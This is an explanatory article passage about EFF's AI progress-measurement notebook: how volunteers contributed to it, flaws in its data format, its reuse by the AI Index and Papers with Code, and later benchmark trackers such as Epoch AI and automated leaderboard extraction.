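A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as enough other models connect the tests they did take. The scale can also track progress after programs have mastered an individual benchmark, whereas EFF's "SOLVED" status records no further improvement. Epoch AI now publishes a continuing index built this way, with 41 benchmarks.

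The drawback is that one number represents everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, a difference that a single scale can't represent. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its influence. EFF's totals had the same weakness, as the Atari games showed.

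Benchmarks on the same subject may not rank models more similarly than benchmarks on different subjects. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and measured how closely models' rankings on them agreed. The median correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 for benchmarks in different ones. These figures rest on few observations, but they are a reason not to read too much into hand-made categories.

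For EFF's purposes, the biggest loss is the blank entries, because the calculation can't include a benchmark with no scores or a problem with no benchmark. Avoiding side effects, which is a problem in EFF's tree, would therefore be missing from this scale.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, kept abilities separate by writing 18 scales for things such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o, a language model, then rated how much of each ability was demanded by each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, from 0 to 5 or more.

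Models get levels on the same scales. An ability of 4 means a model is expected to solve half the questions at level 4. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, gave a simplified example with four abilities. A system with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question needs level 4 in the second ability and the system has only 2.

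In principle, this solves the problem with image comprehension, because a question can demand several abilities at once and doesn't need a single parent. It also lets researchers check whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but according to Zhou and colleagues it mainly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details from the text. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered its intended abilities well and avoided testing others. EFF attached metrics to problems largely by what the tests were supposed to measure, so its tree probably contains many similar errors that nobody could have spotted from the tests' names.

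The ratings also predict results. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate from a question's demands whether a given model would answer it correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question and 0.75 on benchmarks it had never seen. EFF's tree contains no predictions that anyone could check this way, apart from an occasional remark in the text. One was that reading technical documents would "certainly be solved with separate efforts" from general reading comprehension. That has not held up well. GPT-4o, a single general-purpose model, scored 84% on a benchmark of scientific problems and 82% on questions from the US law school admission test, which includes reading comprehension.

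People still chose the 18 scales, but this method makes human judgement easier to test. Five people rated a sample of questions and mostly agreed with one another, and GPT-4o mostly agreed with their consensus. The work covers only language models and text, and has few questions at the highest level, so researchers will have to extend the scales as models improve. It also has no safety scales yet. Zhou and colleagues invited others to write them, much as EFF had asked for metrics in 2017.

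## How outsiders could contribute and who reused the data

EFF could not keep up with the whole research literature alone. In the launch post, EFF asked machine learning researchers whether the information was useful and which important problems, datasets and results were missing. Eckersley and Nasser wrote in the README that datasets were missing because the task was large and there were "a tiny number of us". They wanted the notebook to become a self-sustaining community effort, backed by a coalition of organisations.

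Contributors could add a dataset, enter results from a paper, or propose a problem that people can solve but machines perhaps cannot. They could also pick a task from the repository's issue list, where EFF had labelled some as suitable for volunteers.

### Three ways to send in a change

In the last version, Eckersley and Nasser added the easiest way to contribute, a link beside each table of results (the graphs had none). The link opened GitHub's online editor, where a contributor could add or correct a score and send the edit to EFF as a pull request. Contributors needed only a browser, but they had to write a line of Python and could not rerun the notebook there to check it.

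As an intermediate option, the two earlier versions of the instructions let contributors run the notebook on Microsoft's computers through Azure. Eckersley and Nasser warned that the preprint site arXiv seemed to block requests from Azure, so the notebook could not look up the details of papers there. They also warned that Azure garbled some characters, which made extra work for whoever merged the changes. EFF dropped this option from the final instructions, although the code still contains a workaround for Azure under the comment "terrifying magic".

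To make larger changes, contributors had to run the notebook on their own machines, which first required installing Jupyter, git (a version-control program) and seven Python libraries. Eckersley and Nasser called this "a fairly involved process" and said their instructions "should mostly work".

Much of the difficulty came from how Jupyter saves notebooks. The file includes the code's output, so rerunning a notebook can change the file even if nobody has edited it. Two people who rerun the same notebook can then produce conflicting versions that someone has to reconcile by hand. EFF's remedy was a filter, which contributors set up with two commands. The first makes git run a script called `ipynb_drop_output`, which strips the output before git stores the notebook, so git compares only what people wrote. The second makes git leave the notebook unchanged when checking it out. However, the commands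 save these settings in a file called `.gitconfig` in the project folder, which git does not normally read, so the filter would have done nothing unless a contributor also configured git to use that file.

### Rules for entering a score

EFF most wanted results that were at or near the best in the field when they came out, but it also accepted weaker ones because they help show how the field as a whole is doing. The CIFAR-10 table, for instance, includes a score of 75.86% from May 2015, three months after another program reached 96.53%.

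The rules on dates were stricter. Researchers often post a paper online and revise it later, sometimes with better scores. Eckersley and Nasser told contributors to:

- use the date of the first version if the revisions report the same result;
- use the first version's date and score if a revision improves on it, or enter each version separately if each is interesting or near the frontier;
- link to the exact version of the paper that first reported the score.

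If a paper reports 80% in March and a revision reports 85% in September, dating the 85% result to March would make the graph show the improvement six months too early.

The third rule also let EFF mark which entries someone had checked, without adding a field to the data. If a preprint link ended in a version number, a contributor had found the right version; otherwise, the entry needed another look. EFF needed this because, as it acknowledged, it had not carefully checked the dates for roughly its first 100 measurements. That is about 6% of the 1,636 measurements in the saved copy, but probably a larger share of those entered by hand, since scrapers supplied many of the others. The same acknowledgement is in all three surviving versions, so EFF apparently never finished the checking.

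Some older dates are only rough. All 17 results from 2002 to 2009 for MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, are dated 1 July, presumably a placeholder for papers whose year was known but not the day. This hardly affects a graph covering 15 years, but it could mislead anyone using the data to work out which of two papers from the same year came first.

### What the contributors added

The notebook doesn't show which entries came from Gebhart and Evans, the first two contributors. The two later contributors are easier to connect to particular sections.

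Yann Bayle contributed a section on telling instrumental music from songs. It uses Bayle's own database, SATIN, in which 11% of the tracks are instrumentals. This was the kind of contribution EFF had asked for, because it added a problem that EFF's staff might never have thought of.

Bayle's section would have benefited from a second opinion, because a dataset's creator knows it well but also has an interest in promoting it. Bayle puts human performance at 99% because there are "known examples of possible confusion". That is a reason to set the figure below 100%, but it isn't a measurement. The metric is precision, the share of tracks labelled instrumental that are instrumental. This suits the section's stated purpose of making playlists, where one track with vocals among the instrumentals is an obvious mistake. But precision doesn't count the instrumentals a program misses, so a program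 could score 100% by picking a single easy track.

Dustin Schwenk probably worked on the section on science exams, though EFF does not give Schwenk's affiliation. The section describes 5,059 exam questions from the Allen Institute for AI and the scores of the Institute's own system, Aristo. On the test questions, Aristo correctly answered 61.3% of elementary-school questions without diagrams and 36.3% of those with diagrams. For middle school, the figures were 57.9% and 34.3%. The section credits the Institute's staff with the claim that these were the best scores, a useful caution that the music section lacks.

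The list gained only two names in the months after launch, but it may omit people who just corrected a score. Many more people starred Eckersley and Nasser's repository, which had 445 stars in May 2026 according to SourcePulse, a site that catalogues GitHub projects. A star is only a bookmark, however, and SourcePulse counted no new issues or pull requests in the preceding 30 days.

### What it cost to keep data as Python

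In the final version, the problem of avoiding undesirable side effects has an explanatory note, but whoever wrote it made a typing error:

```python
avoiding_side_effects.nodes = """..."""
```

The note on side effects is stored under `nodes`, while the other notes are under `notes`. Python lets a programmer add a field to an object by naming it, so it created `nodes` without warning. The export code copies every field, whatever its name, and would have copied the error too. Anyone who used the exported data to list the notes on safety problems would have found nothing for side effects. According to that note, the problem is hard because there are too many constraints on good behaviour to write them all into a goal, and some are too difficult to express.

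A database with fixed columns would have rejected `nodes`, and one with a fixed list of tags would also have caught "languge". Two other notes, on adversarial examples and on defensive security tools, stop mid-sentence, an error that needed a human reader because neither check would have caught it.

Keeping data as code also made contributions harder to accept. A missing bracket in a list of scores can stop the whole notebook from running, and a maintainer who tests a pull request has to run a stranger's code. The format did let EFF put a score, a link and a comment about its doubts side by side, which was convenient for a few people who knew the code, but less so for the large community EFF hoped to attract.

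### The JSON export and the licences

The JSON file that the notebook writes at the end is called `progress.json`. Its structure is roughly this:

```
problems
    name, tags, notes and other fields
    names of subproblems and parent problems
    metrics
        name, unit and other fields
        measures (one entry per score)
```

A program can rebuild the hierarchy by matching the names. The export omits code comments, so a reader of the JSON would see five pedestrian-detection metrics with no scores and no explanation why.

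EFF warned that the format was "not yet a stable API", so it might change and break programs that relied on it. The saved copy ran on Python 2. Under Python 3, its export code would have replaced each list of subproblems with meaningless text, because it converts anything it does not recognise to text instead of stopping with an error. The final version fixes this.

EFF regarded much of the notebook as data that nobody can copyright. It released the rest of its own material, and that of its GitHub contributors, under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit as long as adapted versions have the same terms. People could choose to use the source code under the GNU General Public License instead, which is more common for software. Pictures and text from other sources kept their own terms.

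### Two projects that used the data

The first AI Index, in 2017, took its series of Switchboard error rates from EFF. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* lists EFF among the data providers, along with the publisher Elsevier and the job site Indeed. The index's steering committee included Jack Clark, whose own collection of results had gone into the EFF notebook. The index needed only the Switchboard series, not EFF's problem hierarchy, in which speech recognition has no subproblems.

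Papers with Code made broader use of the notebook. The website linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked their results in leaderboards, which are tables of scores on the same test. To fill the leaderboards, its developers wrote `sota-extractor` (SOTA stands for "state of the art"), a program that included a converter for EFF's tables. Ecosyste.ms' *The SOTA extractor pipeline* dates the program to December 2018, a year after EFF stopped updating the data.

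The two formats are similar enough that most of the records have an obvious counterpart:

| EFF notebook | Papers with Code | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Task | Subproblems become subtasks |
| Metric | Dataset with a results table | One table can have several kinds of score |
| Measurement | Row in the table | A row can also link to code and trained models |
| Tags, status and target | No equivalent | The information is lost |

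Papers with Code improved the results tables by allowing more than one score in a row. Researchers report two scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, one for exact answers and one that gives credit for partial overlap. EFF's system treats these as separate metrics, so a contributor has to enter each program twice.

But its format had no place for the judgements EFF had added, such as whether a problem was solved, related to safety or within the ability of most people. EFF's blank entries would have fitted, because a task could exist without a dataset. They would have been hard to distinguish from tasks nobody had filled in yet, as they already were in EFF's notebook.

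### When the updates stopped

EFF's archived page lists the project as active only in 2017 and does not say why it ended. Eckersley left in 2018, too late to explain the end, though his departure may help explain why nobody resumed the work. SourcePulse dated the last change to the repository to about five years before May 2026, so somebody edited the files around 2020 or 2021. That edit may have been routine maintenance, since EFF says it has not updated the project since 2017.

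The hoped-for coalition does not appear in any surviving version. The AI Index was also meant to be a community effort, and Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived it, said it would succeed only as one. But it started with a steering committee, a hired project manager, and money from Google, Microsoft and others, which are probably a large part of why it became an annual report. EFF was asking volunteers to do repetitive, endless work on a project with no visible plan for who would review their contributions in later years.

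Other researchers kept citing the notebook after the updates ended. Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2021), in *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research*, listed it alongside Papers with Code among the well-known collections of AI results.

### How later trackers kept up

Papers with Code, a far larger project than EFF's, also closed. It had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to one of its creators, cited by Coursera. That is over ten times as many leaderboards as EFF had metrics. Codesota, a site that presents itself as a successor, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that Meta shut down the original site in July 2025 and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The data is still public under an open licence, but the leaderboards are no longer on the site. EFF's project is still online at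 its original address, perhaps because an archived page costs almost nothing to keep.

Niels Rogge relaunched Papers with Code at a new address in May 2026. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reported about 3,000 results in the first week or so. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, which removes most of the typing that EFF needed volunteers for. At launch, however, the site still relied on Rogge alone to check the results.

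Unlike EFF, Epoch AI ran the tests itself. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a system that keeps the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question, and lets readers look through them. Epoch AI also records which version of its code produced each result, so readers can check the test conditions directly. EFF could only link to papers, so when two papers gave different scores for the same Atari program, readers had to work out why from what the researchers had written.

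Running the tests also lets Epoch AI add a new model without waiting for a paper, often on the day of the model's release. This would have been much harder in 2017, when most entries in the notebook were programs that researchers had trained for one task, and an outsider would often have had to rebuild the program before testing it. Today one general-purpose model can take many tests. This approach requires paid staff and money for computing, and it narrows the choice of benchmarks because Epoch AI has to set up each one.

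The third approach is to have software extract scores from papers. EFF's hierarchy already included the problem of extracting major results from a scientific paper, with the metric "Automatically find new relevant ML results on arXiv" listed under it with the status "?". A program that did this well could have taken over much of the notebook's upkeep.

Kabongo and colleagues reported an early score of 93% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones, but for an easier task than building a full leaderboard. Their program identified the task, dataset and type of score in each paper by choosing from combinations it already knew. It did not extract the score itself, which is the part a leaderboard most needs.

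Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) found in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* that researchers had defined the task in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. The averaging method also affects the results. In one experiment they repeated, the program found 47.5% of the correct entries when they averaged paper by paper, but 34.9% when they counted all the entries together. Programs that can recognise new datasets also have trouble with duplicate names, much as EFF's Atari scraper did with Pitfall.

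Most of these programs also keep only the best score from each paper. That is enough for a graph of records, and it fits EFF's preference for results near the frontier. But keeping only the best score would have excluded the low score for DMN+ on bAbI, which came from a paper about a competing system. Timmer and colleagues want programs to extract every result, along with details of how the researchers obtained it.

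By 2026 language models could reliably pick out individual facts, such as a dataset's name, but *MetaLead* (2026) found that they still had difficulty combining the facts into correct entries. Narrowing the subject helps. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tracker limited to programs that learn from networks of connected items, such as molecules or social networks. A language model first screens papers by title and abstract, then reads the relevant sections and parts of each table to work out which results belong to which dataset. The system adds an entry only if its task matches the leaderboard's. It found recent results missing from an established, manually updated leaderboard.
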